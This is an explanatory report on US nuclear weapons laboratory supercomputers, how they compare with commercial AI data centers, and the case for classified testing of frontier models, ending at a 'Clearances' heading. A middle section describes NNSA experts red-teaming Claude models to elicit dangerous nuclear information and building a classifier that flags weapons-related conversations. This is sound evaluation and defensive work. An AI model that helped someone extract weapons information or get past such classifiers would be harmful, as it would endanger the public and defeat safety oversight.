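# US Nuclear Weapons Laboratory Supercomputers in the Age of Commercial Frontier AI

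## What the weapons laboratories' supercomputers are for

The Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program develops the software and buys the supercomputers that the United States uses to simulate its nuclear weapons. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for those weapons, and serves three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia, based in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California. For decades these laboratories have had some of the fastest computers in the world. AI companies have since built data centers with far more computing power of the kind AI needs, and two proposals have followed: that the laboratories should test the most capable commercial ("frontier") models against nuclear secrets, and that the government should own AI computers instead of renting them. The case for each depends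 on what the laboratories' machines do now.

### Simulation in place of testing

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, though the Senate has never approved it. In Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), Rob Neely, who directs weapon simulation at Livermore, gave two reasons for simulating weapons. The warheads' aging parts may not behave as expected, and finding out whether this matters takes detailed modeling. The country may also one day need a new weapon quickly, and simulation would shorten the search for a workable design.

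A weapons code divides the device into a mesh of small cells and advances in tiny time steps. At each step it solves equations for the detonation of the explosive, the flow of material, the behavior of metals under extreme pressure and the travel of radiation. Physicists then repeat the run with slightly different inputs, because nobody knows the properties of the materials exactly. The spread of results across this ensemble of runs indicates how far to trust the answer. Three-dimensional runs at fine resolution take so much computer time that large ensembles have mostly been in one or two dimensions.

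Simulations are of little use unless the code is right, so ASC funds verification, which checks that a code solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the results match real observations. The observations come from old nuclear tests and from new laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Every year the laboratories use the simulations, test data and experiments to prepare a report to the President and Congress on the reliability of the stockpile.

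### What the ASC program pays for

Computers are only one part of ASC. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* divides the program into seven subprograms. Three cover the weapons codes, the physics models and data behind the codes, and verification and validation. A fourth covers the machines and their system software, and a fifth covers buildings, electricity and user support. The sixth adapts weapons expertise for intelligence agencies that study foreign nuclear programs. The seventh, Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security, develops AI tools for design, manufacturing and certification, and provides dedicated AI computing at the classification levels that NNSA offices need.

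One of the more modest of these tools is an AI agent that Sandia researchers built to remove small holes and rounded edges from a computer model of a part so that a simulation can run on it. An engineer types the instruction in ordinary English, and the agent finishes in under a second. The same job used to take hours or days, according to NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025).

Congress gave ASC $866.0 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026, up from $850.0 million the year before. For fiscal 2027 the Department of Energy requested $909.8 million, 5.1 percent more, and projected $1.03 billion by fiscal 2031. The 2027 figure is about 3 percent of the $27.4 billion requested for all weapons activities, and it is still only a request. Congress authorizes NNSA's spending in one annual act and provides the money in another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National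 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. A tax and spending law of July 2025 added a one-time $115 million for AI in nuclear security, on top of the yearly figures.

The three laboratories share the largest machines, which Los Alamos and Livermore take turns hosting. Los Alamos had Trinity and now has Crossroads, while Livermore had Sierra and now has El Capitan. The next machine, Mission, will go to Los Alamos, and the one after it to Livermore. Sandia hosts prototypes. Its Spectra machine has 128 experimental accelerators that prioritize tasks while a program runs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting* describes the tests that Sandia leads on Spectra with the other two laboratories. Ordinary clusters handle much of the daily work. One of them, Lynx, entered service at Livermore in June 2026 (Chen, 2026,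 *Cornelis-powered Lynx supercomputer enters service at LLNL, expanding NNSA computing capacity*).

### El Capitan

El Capitan is NNSA's first exascale computer, able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it around more than 44,000 AMD chips. The Department of Energy puts its total cost at $620.4 million, including a final $51.3 million in fiscal 2025. Livermore's ASC funding fell from $297.4 million in 2025 to $238.2 million in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Tables* (2026). The drop is probably mostly due to the end of payments for El Capitan.

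Each of El Capitan's chips is an accelerated processing unit, which combines a conventional processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU) in one package. The GPU does thousands of similar calculations at once. The two processors share one memory, whereas in Sierra they had separate memories and programmers had to write code to move data between them. El Capitan has about 11,000 nodes of four chips each. It needs about 35 megawatts, and Livermore built 85 megawatts of supply so that a second machine of this class could run alongside it.

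The peak speed is 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 billion billion operations a second, in double precision (FP64). Double precision is arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. Low precision is arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the standard 16-bit format holds about three digits. Adding 0.0001 to 1 ten thousand times gives 2 in double precision, apart from a tiny rounding error. In the 16-bit format it gives 1, because the next number above 1 that the format can hold is about 1.001, so each addition rounds back down. Physics simulations accumulate small changes in the same way, and most of them need double precision. AI models can use lower precision because their output depends on billions of parameters together, and small errors in individual parameters usually have little effect.

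El Capitan is much faster at lower-precision arithmetic. In the June 2025 rankings, where it came first, it reached 1.742 exaflops on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a very large system of equations in double precision. On a benchmark that allows mixed precision, it reached 16.7 exaflops, nearly ten times as much. On a third test, which is closer to real scientific work because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, it reached 0.01741 exaflops, one percent of its Linpack speed. Headline speeds in either precision are therefore a poor guide to how fast a weapons code will run.

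Livermore moved El Capitan to its classified network at the end of March 2025. NNSA reported that designers soon used it for that year's stockpile assessment, running ensembles of three-dimensional simulations at medium resolution and several single simulations at high resolution. Tuolumne, a smaller system with the same chips, remains open for unclassified research in fields such as astrophysics and medicine.

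The move is necessary because of a legal category called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act defines as information on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and related matters. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. If a simulation on El Capitan produces the detailed shape of an imploding plutonium core, that output is Restricted Data as soon as the run ends. Access to the most sensitive Restricted Data requires both a need to know and a Q clearance, which DOE grants after a background investigation. A physicist who holds a Q clearance and works on one warhead is not automatically allowed to read the files on another.

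### Mission and Vision

Mission will replace Crossroads at Los Alamos. HPE is again the builder, this time with Nvidia chips, and the Department of Energy has budgeted $250 million, about 40 percent of what El Capitan cost. Los Alamos has split the machine into three partitions with different hardware and shared storage. *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) describes the purpose of each partition.

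Ranger has only CPUs. It is for the most complex three-dimensional weapon simulations, which branch constantly and access scattered places in memory. GPUs handle such simulations badly. Los Alamos expects a Ranger node to run the three laboratories' codes more than three times as fast as a Crossroads node, and expects the codes to need little more than recompiling.

Sandstone has four Nvidia Rubin GPUs in each node. It will train AI models and run medium-sized, arithmetic-heavy simulations. Codes that model a single kind of physics are expected to run 13 times as fast on it as on Crossroads.

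Starlight uses the same GPUs but links the 72 in each rack so closely that they can share one large memory. It is mainly for running frontier AI models, including agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. It has only two racks, or 144 GPUs, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026).

The split between Sandstone and Starlight follows the two stages of an AI model, training and inference. In training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and a program measures the error, slightly adjusts the model's parameters and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference runs the finished model, as when a physicist asks it to find a bug in a simulation code. The trained parameters are called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing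 the model. At 16 bits each, 500 billion parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

Los Alamos expects Sandstone to train models with more than 500 billion parameters. The machine plausibly has enough memory for this. Each Rubin GPU holds 280 gigabytes, so the four in one node could hold a 500-billion-parameter model for inference. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or eight terabytes for a model of that size, which would need at least 29 GPUs. The training time is harder to judge, because Los Alamos gave neither the number of Sandstone's GPUs nor the amount of text it plans to use. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter and every word fragment in the training text, so 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would need 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A model of that size trained on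 a modest amount of text would be a useful research project, but its parameter count alone would not make it comparable to a frontier company's product.

Mission is also a response to a shift in the chip market. The Department of Energy told Congress that industry is evolving "beyond and away from" NNSA's scientific computing needs. Los Alamos spends its development money on the few features that AI customers do not ask for, chiefly fast memory access for irregular codes, and accepts the rest of the technology as designed for the AI market. This seems sensible for a buyer of its size, though it leaves the program dependent on Nvidia's choices for much larger customers.

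The sixteen-month schedule starts with Starlight, which was due in November 2026. Small test systems are to follow from January to March 2027, another test machine in August, and the two big partitions, Ranger and Sandstone, in September. Mission is to begin production work on Secret Restricted Data in March 2028. It is unclear whether Starlight arrived on time. In early December 2026, the laboratory's July page still listed it as "arriving later in 2026", and no announcement of its delivery had surfaced. The main text of Los Alamos's June newsletter also conflicts with the November date, since it has deliveries beginning in 2027.

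Mission has a companion, Vision, for AI and open science. NNSA (2025) announced that Mission would be used to assess and modernize the stockpile without nuclear testing, and Vision to advance AI, including large general-purpose models and agents, for national security, energy and science. HPE (2025) described Vision's applications as unclassified. The two machines share a technology, and NNSA (2026) expects them to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. In its 2025 announcement, NNSA mentioned the $115 million for AI but did not say how much of it, if any, would pay for Vision.

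### Three kinds of machine

Large computers at DOE laboratories fall into three groups with different budgets and users, though news reports often treat them all as nuclear weapons computers.

| Group | Examples | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| ASC systems | El Capitan, Crossroads, Mission, Lynx | Weapons simulation, most of it classified |
| Other machines at the weapons laboratories | Venado, Vision, Veritas | AI and general research |
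| Machines at Office of Science laboratories | Frontier, Aurora, Lux, Discovery, Equinox, Solstice | Open science |

Venado, at Los Alamos, is the machine most often misclassified. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips that pair a CPU with a GPU and another 920 that have only CPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer*, and it is now best known as the machine on which Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models. Los Alamos has described it as "built for unclassified research", in a passage that Lockwood quotes. It has no number in the ASC series, in which Crossroads is the third system, El Capitan the fourth and Mission the fifth. The Department of Energy's table of major equipment for the weapons research programs lists those three systems but not Venado or Vision. Most likely, Venado and Vision belong to Los Alamos more broadly and ASC did not buy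 them, though no public document establishes who paid. Veritas is a clearer case, because the laboratory's own Institutional Computing program will run it for research that the laboratory directs.

The Office of Science is a part of DOE separate from NNSA. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* for fiscal 2027 lists $7.14 billion for the office and $32.80 billion for NNSA. The office's laboratories include Oak Ridge, home of Frontier, and Argonne, home of Aurora. AIP reported that Argonne is also working with Oracle and Nvidia on Equinox and on Solstice, which is to be the largest AI supercomputer in the laboratory system. Oak Ridge also has Lux, which *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission to go live. The Genesis Mission is the Trump administration's plan to combine the laboratories' computers, AI and science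 in one platform, and it has no special connection with the computer named Mission.

Funding sometimes crosses these lines. Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified counterpart, is funded from the weapons budget, the nonproliferation budget and Livermore's overhead funds. The 2027 request also includes $70 million for "secure AI compute capabilities for NNSA" at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Office of Science laboratory.

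## How far commercial AI data centers exceed the laboratories' machines

El Capitan ranks second in double precision on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest known supercomputers. But in the low precision that AI uses, it has about 4 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI.

### Two rankings

The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on the Linpack benchmark. In the November 2026 list, China's LineShine has 2.198 exaflops and El Capitan has 1.809, slightly more than in June 2025, when El Capitan was still first. LineShine also leads on the benchmark that mainly tests memory, with 22 petaflops (0.022 exaflops) to El Capitan's 17.41 (Ma, 2026, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*).

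LineShine has no GPUs. It has more than 22,000 nodes with two 304-core CPUs each, and it drew 42 megawatts during its Linpack run, according to *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026). It is the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500 list since 2017, but China probably had comparable machines earlier. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) lists two, OceanLight and Tianhe-3A, that never appeared in the official results.

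AI computing power needs a different unit, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses the H100-equivalent. This is the peak low-precision speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. Epoch AI put Colossus 2, which is not on the TOP500, at 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and projected 1.1 million for July 1.

### Why AI clusters are missing from the TOP500

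Entering the TOP500 is voluntary, and most AI companies don't do it. To get a good Linpack score, engineers have to test groups of nodes, fix or exclude the slow ones and tune the settings. On a large system, this could interrupt training for a week or more, according to ADMIN Magazine's *SC25 Highlights*. The lost computing time would be expensive. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, or about $290 million a week, for all of Colossus 1 (the older Memphis site) and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

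Some clusters might also do badly on Linpack. As a run proceeds, the remaining calculation shrinks, so the processors spend more of their time waiting for messages from one another. A cluster with a slow network would score poorly, and so would one that cannot run for hours without a failure. *Colossus versus El Capitan* mentions both possibilities but adds that companies seldom give their reasons. A few companies do take part, including Microsoft, which has entered a machine that ranked fourth, and the Italian oil company Eni, which has two in the current top ten.

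The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). The Next Platform (2025) had counted 45 a year earlier. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the drop to AI data centers buying up new hardware. This is plausible, but the count alone is not enough to establish it. Morgan blames budgets for the slow growth of supercomputing, and the count also omits new machines whose owners submit no results. Supercomputing is still growing, since the speed needed for a place in the lower ranks rose again. The low number is probably a sign that the list covers a shrinking share of the world's large computers.

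### El Capitan and Colossus 2

At low precision, each of El Capitan's roughly 44,000 AMD chips is about as fast as an H100, so the machine has about 44,000 H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 El Capitan had 22 percent of the performance of the first Colossus, which then had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. That also works out to 44,000. Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, has 25 times El Capitan's performance.

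Real programs run well below peak speed because processors wait for data and for each other. If both machines run at 35 percent of peak, El Capitan performs 44,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁹, operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 2 would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ in the same time, which would take El Capitan a little over six years.

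The ratio is more reliable than the totals. Using the 40 percent utilization that Pilz and colleagues assume would raise both totals by a seventh and leave the six-year figure unchanged. The ratio changes only if one machine achieves higher utilization than the other. If the laboratories achieved only 20 percent on El Capitan, which is possible because its engineers set it up for physics, the six years would become almost eleven.

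The figure for Colossus 2 was a projection, but the expansion seems to have happened. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked the site as the largest AI data center in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, about 27 times what El Capitan needs. Choosing another site would change the comparison little, since Epoch AI also projected about a million H100-equivalents each for Meta's Prometheus in October and OpenAI's Abilene site in November.

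A bigger problem is that Epoch counts all the computing capacity at a site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, so a single training run is unlikely to get all of it. Likewise, training AI on all of El Capitan for ninety days would prevent it from running weapons simulations during that time.

### What a frontier model needs

Companies publish little about how they train their best models, and Epoch AI has had only limited data on them since early 2025. Two rough methods give estimates for 2026 that differ by a factor of eight.

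One way to estimate the largest training run of mid-2026 is to extend the past trend. By the usual estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, required about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which El Capitan could perform in 15 days. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024. If this growth continued, the largest run of mid-2026 would require about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 70 days on all of Colossus 2 and nearly five years on El Capitan.

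The other method starts from the speed of the machines. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. At that ratio, a 90-day run would use a tenth of Colossus 2 and take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which El Capitan could do in seven or eight months.

Glenn Lockwood, who worked on the design of Microsoft's AI training clusters and now works for a storage company, would probably favor the lower figure. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), he argues that better models no longer require ever larger machines. OpenAI trained a very large model on a huge new Microsoft system, released it in February 2025 and withdrew it within months. OpenAI's first reasoning model was a success, and Lockwood infers that it was trained on a smaller, older system. Most of the couple of dozen commercial training runs he looked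 at seemed to use moderately sized clusters for hours or days.

Lockwood thinks companies keep building giant sites mostly because of sunk costs, since they planned the current ones around 2023. That explanation is less convincing for the sites that Epoch AI expects in late 2027 and early 2028, two of which would have at least 3.5 million H100-equivalents each. Their owners evidently still expect to use that much capacity, though perhaps for inference.

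Even if Lockwood is right about training runs, total capacity matters because the final run is only a small part of the work. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and training computing went to experiments. On the lower estimate, the laboratories could perhaps train one large model a year with El Capitan, but they would have no time left on it for the experiments needed to decide what to train.

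### From public to private machines

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, TOP500 entries and records of notable AI models. They included systems that, when they began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. In their data, the private share of total performance rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent.

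The leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading government and university systems. Epoch AI's rates, 2.7 and 1.8, differ slightly because it compares all the installed capacity in each sector instead of the leading machines.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but there is little doubt that capacity has shifted toward private owners. Governments disclose more about their computers than companies do, so the missing systems are probably mostly private and the shift may be larger than the dataset suggests.

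These figures stop in March 2025. Epoch AI's newer estimates cover companies and the world as a whole, but do not update the public share. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. In May 2026, Epoch put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan would be 0.2 percent of that total.

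El Capitan has fallen behind the largest single site faster than the older growth rates implied. It had 22 percent of the leader's performance in March 2025 and 4 percent sixteen months later. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and government purchasing is much too slow to keep up. The first Colossus took 122 days to set up, whereas the joint program that bought Frontier and El Capitan ran for years. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a scientific computing community that has accepted this gap and now wonders what its purpose is without the biggest GPU clusters.

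### Could a commercial cluster do El Capitan's work?

The laboratories' machines are far behind in AI, and on paper a commercial data center can exceed them in double precision too. An H100 can do about 60 teraflops (trillion operations a second) in double precision, about the same as one of El Capitan's chips. *Colossus versus El Capitan* therefore credits the first 100,000 chips of Colossus with six exaflops, twice El Capitan's peak.

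Newer AI chips make the comparison harder because some are much slower in double precision. Nvidia's specifications list about 40 double-precision teraflops for each GPU in its GB200 systems, but only about 1.3 for the GB300, which came a year later. Nvidia gave most of the chip space previously used for double precision to low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed that Colossus 2 has 330,000 GB200 GPUs and 220,000 GB300 GPUs, which is partly a guess.

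| System | GPUs | Double-precision peak |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,000 AMD chips | 2.8 exaflops |
| First Colossus, 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 6 exaflops |
| Colossus 2, assumed mix | 330,000 GB200 and 220,000 GB300 | 13.5 exaflops |
| A site of the same size with only GB300 | 550,000 GB300 | 0.7 exaflops |

Nearly all of Colossus 2's double-precision speed comes from its older GPUs. A site with only the newer type would be at least 25 times the size of El Capitan in AI terms but have a quarter of its double-precision peak. Chip makers are starting to sell separate products for AI and simulation. AMD's next generation has a version for each. AMD projects more than 200 teraflops in double precision for the simulation version, the MI430X, according to StorageReview's *AMD Powers 4 of the Top 10 on the June 2026 TOP500*.

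Software can recover some of the double-precision speed that AI chips have lost. A method called the Ozaki scheme splits each 64-bit number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the fast low-precision circuits and adds up the results. *SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) explains that the scheme can match the accuracy of double-precision hardware and run much faster. The TOP500 does not allow it in Linpack, though. The scheme works for multiplying large matrices, but weapons codes spend much of their time on other things.

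The main bottleneck for weapons codes is fetching data from memory. AI chips have very fast memory, because inference needs it too, but they work best when reading long continuous blocks, and weapons codes read from scattered locations. A cluster with five times El Capitan's peak might run a given weapons code several times faster or hardly faster, and nobody can tell which from the specifications.

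Networks are a smaller obstacle. In a simulation, each processor handles one region of the device and swaps boundary values with its neighbors at every time step, so many small messages must arrive quickly. In AI training, processors exchange fewer and much larger messages, so the big AI clusters have excellent networks designed more for high capacity than for short delays. Moving the codes would also take work, though the laboratories have already run them on Nvidia GPUs in the Sierra supercomputer.

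Secrecy is the strongest barrier to running weapons simulations on commercial clusters. The simulations produce Restricted Data, so they need a classified network and cleared staff. Colossus 2 has several customers, and its operators built it for commercial work. A company could close off one building and staff it with cleared people, but the building would then be a classified facility and could no longer serve ordinary customers. Commercial clusters, at least those with older GPUs, probably have the hardware to do a good part of El Capitan's work, but they could not do it as they operate today.

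### Which tasks the gap affects

For weapons simulation, LineShine is a better comparison for El Capitan than Colossus 2, which is mostly irrelevant. The greater risk to the laboratories is that chip makers will lose interest in double precision, though the MI430X suggests that this has not happened yet.

The gap matters most for training frontier models. Even on the lower estimate, training one would occupy all of El Capitan for most of a year, and by then the companies would probably have moved on to newer models. The laboratories can still train smaller models on their own data, and El Capitan could easily handle a training run the size of GPT-4's.

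The computing power needed for inference depends on how many people the machine has to serve. If half of OpenAI's capacity went to inference at the end of 2025, it had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents serving around a billion users. At that rate, a machine of El Capitan's size could serve 50 million people. The three weapons laboratories have tens of thousands of employees. Agents that work all day use far more computing power than the average chatbot user, but one such machine would be enough even if every employee used 500 times as much as that average user.

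## Whether frontier models should be tested inside the weapons laboratories

Testing a finished model is mostly inference, so the laboratories could do it even though they are too far behind to train frontier models. The proposal is for classified evaluation, which means testing a model with secret questions, with secret expertise or on a secret network. The case for doing this at the weapons laboratories has four premises:

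1. Only people with secret knowledge can judge some dangerous abilities.
2. Most of those people are cleared staff at the laboratories.
3. The tests have to run on secure computers.
4. The laboratories have enough such computers or can get them.

For nuclear weapons, the premises about knowledge are strong. The premises about computers are mostly true too, but they give less support to the argument for testing inside the laboratories, because other places also have secure computers.

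### Why a nuclear test may itself be secret

To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator could describe a flawed design and ask the model to find the flaw. This would be a better test than textbook questions, because a model that knows reactor physics may still be wrong about the steps where most attempts fail. But the correct answer would be Restricted Data, because it is information on weapon design. The questions may be Restricted Data too, since the flaws that weapons designers choose to ask about would show a reader where the difficulties lie.

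Grading the models' answers raises the same problem. Models write fluently whether or not they are right, and a company's own physicists cannot reliably tell a workable idea from a plausible mistake. A weapons designer can, but marking an answer "correct" confirms classified information. The questions, answers and grades therefore have to stay on a classified network, accessible only to people with a Q clearance and a need to know.

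Evaluators without security clearances can still test a model on the open literature. A low score would be reassuring, but current models probably score high on most published physics, and a high score is little evidence of how a model would do on the secret steps.

### NNSA's work with Anthropic

In April 2024 NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with experts trying to make the model give out dangerous nuclear information. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic drew on its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which operates cloud regions for secret and top-secret government work, so the model probably ran in Amazon's cloud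 rather than on a laboratory supercomputer.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a second AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

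NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they checked the classifier with artificial conversations. Anthropic generated these from NNSA's example prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed or corrected the labels. They then repeated the process. Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and that 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct.

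Those three figures are consistent only if about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. If the test used 300, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Zero false alarms in 80 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, and a rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

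The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A further step, which summarizes many flagged conversations together, identified the current-events conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

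NNSA's list is better evidence for the laboratories' role than the accuracy figures. Weapons experts used their secret knowledge in a classified setting to produce a list that uncleared engineers could use every day. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could copy it. The experts will have to repeat the exercise as models improve, but they do not have to examine every conversation or product.

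### How much computing the tests need

A model with one trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. A rack of 72 Rubin chips with 280 gigabytes each has about 20 terabytes of memory, so the model would use about 5% of one rack. Mission's Starlight partition has two such racks. Most of the remaining memory would go to the tests, because each running session needs its own record of the text processed so far.

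Testing a model with short questions also takes little computing. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each word fragment, so 1,000 questions of 1,000 fragments each would need 2 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with a trillion parameters. But short questions don't test much of what current models can do. An agent makes a plan, writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes, and a single agent run can use a million fragments, as many as all 1,000 short questions together.

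Evaluators also need many runs, because a model's behavior varies randomly from one run to the next. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs.

A model may fail at a weapons task only because nobody trained it for that task, and a country that stole the weights could do the training itself. Evaluators therefore have to train the model further to find out what such a country could achieve. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes of memory, compared with about one terabyte to run it. If the training text is Restricted Data, the modified weights presumably become Restricted Data too, and the laboratory could not return that copy to the company.

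The table gives rough times for a trillion-parameter model on two racks, assuming that one Rubin chip is equivalent to four H100s and that the chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed when generating text and 35 percent when training.

| Job | Operations | Time on two racks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short questions | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 35 seconds |
| Further training on a billion fragments of text | 6 × 10²¹ | 8 hours |
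| 10,000 agent runs of a million fragments each | 2 × 10²² | 4 days |
| Training by trial and error on 100,000 agent runs | 8 × 10²³ | 75 days |

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each fragment, which would shorten all of these times. Even without that reduction, Starlight could finish every job except the last within a month if its other users gave up their time. El Capitan could in principle finish the last one in about a day.

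The laboratories have enough computing power for serious tests, but their main advantage is their staff. Most of the tests would need only a few racks of computers in any secure building, as the use of Amazon's cloud suggests.

### Who tests frontier models now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested. It belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, by 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. All five companies have submitted models, as the law firm Taft noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

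By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. Laboratory staff could therefore contribute to an evaluation without a program of their own. NIST did not say how many evaluations used classified networks.

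Early in 2026 CAISI also sought computing from industry, publishing a notice for companies that could host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, hosts should set up newly released models quickly, expand capacity rapidly, run reliably and keep none of the data from the tests. NIST hoped to award a contract by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. A commercial host makes sense for this work because the weights are already public and most of the questions are presumably unclassified, but it would not be suitable for a nuclear test set.

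### Orders and bills

DOE's role in testing was clearest under President Biden. Biden's (2024) *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave Commerce the voluntary, unclassified testing of cyber, biological, chemical and other risks, but reserved nuclear risk for DOE. NNSA had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic testing" for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The think tank R Street explained that this task included classified and unclassified tests, red-teaming and secure transfer of models. AIP noted that DOE also had to report to the president every year.

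President Trump rescinded that memorandum on June 5, 2026. Its replacement, NSPM-11, puts speed of adoption ahead of caution, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The article's list of those given new tasks includes the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency, but not the Secretary of Energy, who is one of NSPM-11's addressees. It is unclear whether any presidential order still requires NNSA to test AI models. The testing may well continue, because NNSA started it six months before Biden issued his memorandum.

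Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on pre-release review that focuses on cyberattacks and gives DOE no named role. The NSA director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* expressly rules out using the section to create a licensing requirement. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

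The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), a Senate bill, would go much further by creating a DOE testing program for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about what El Capitan could perform in eleven weeks. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those that refused could not deploy the model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The program would offer classified testing and end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill assigns the program to DOE as a whole and does not mention the weapons laboratories.

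The bill's prospects are poor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still asking for a vote in mid-September 2026, when House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Without a vote in both chambers, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. An earlier bill lapsed the same way. According to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), it would have given DOE $2.4 billion a year for AI, including mandatory risk evaluation.

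### Clearances

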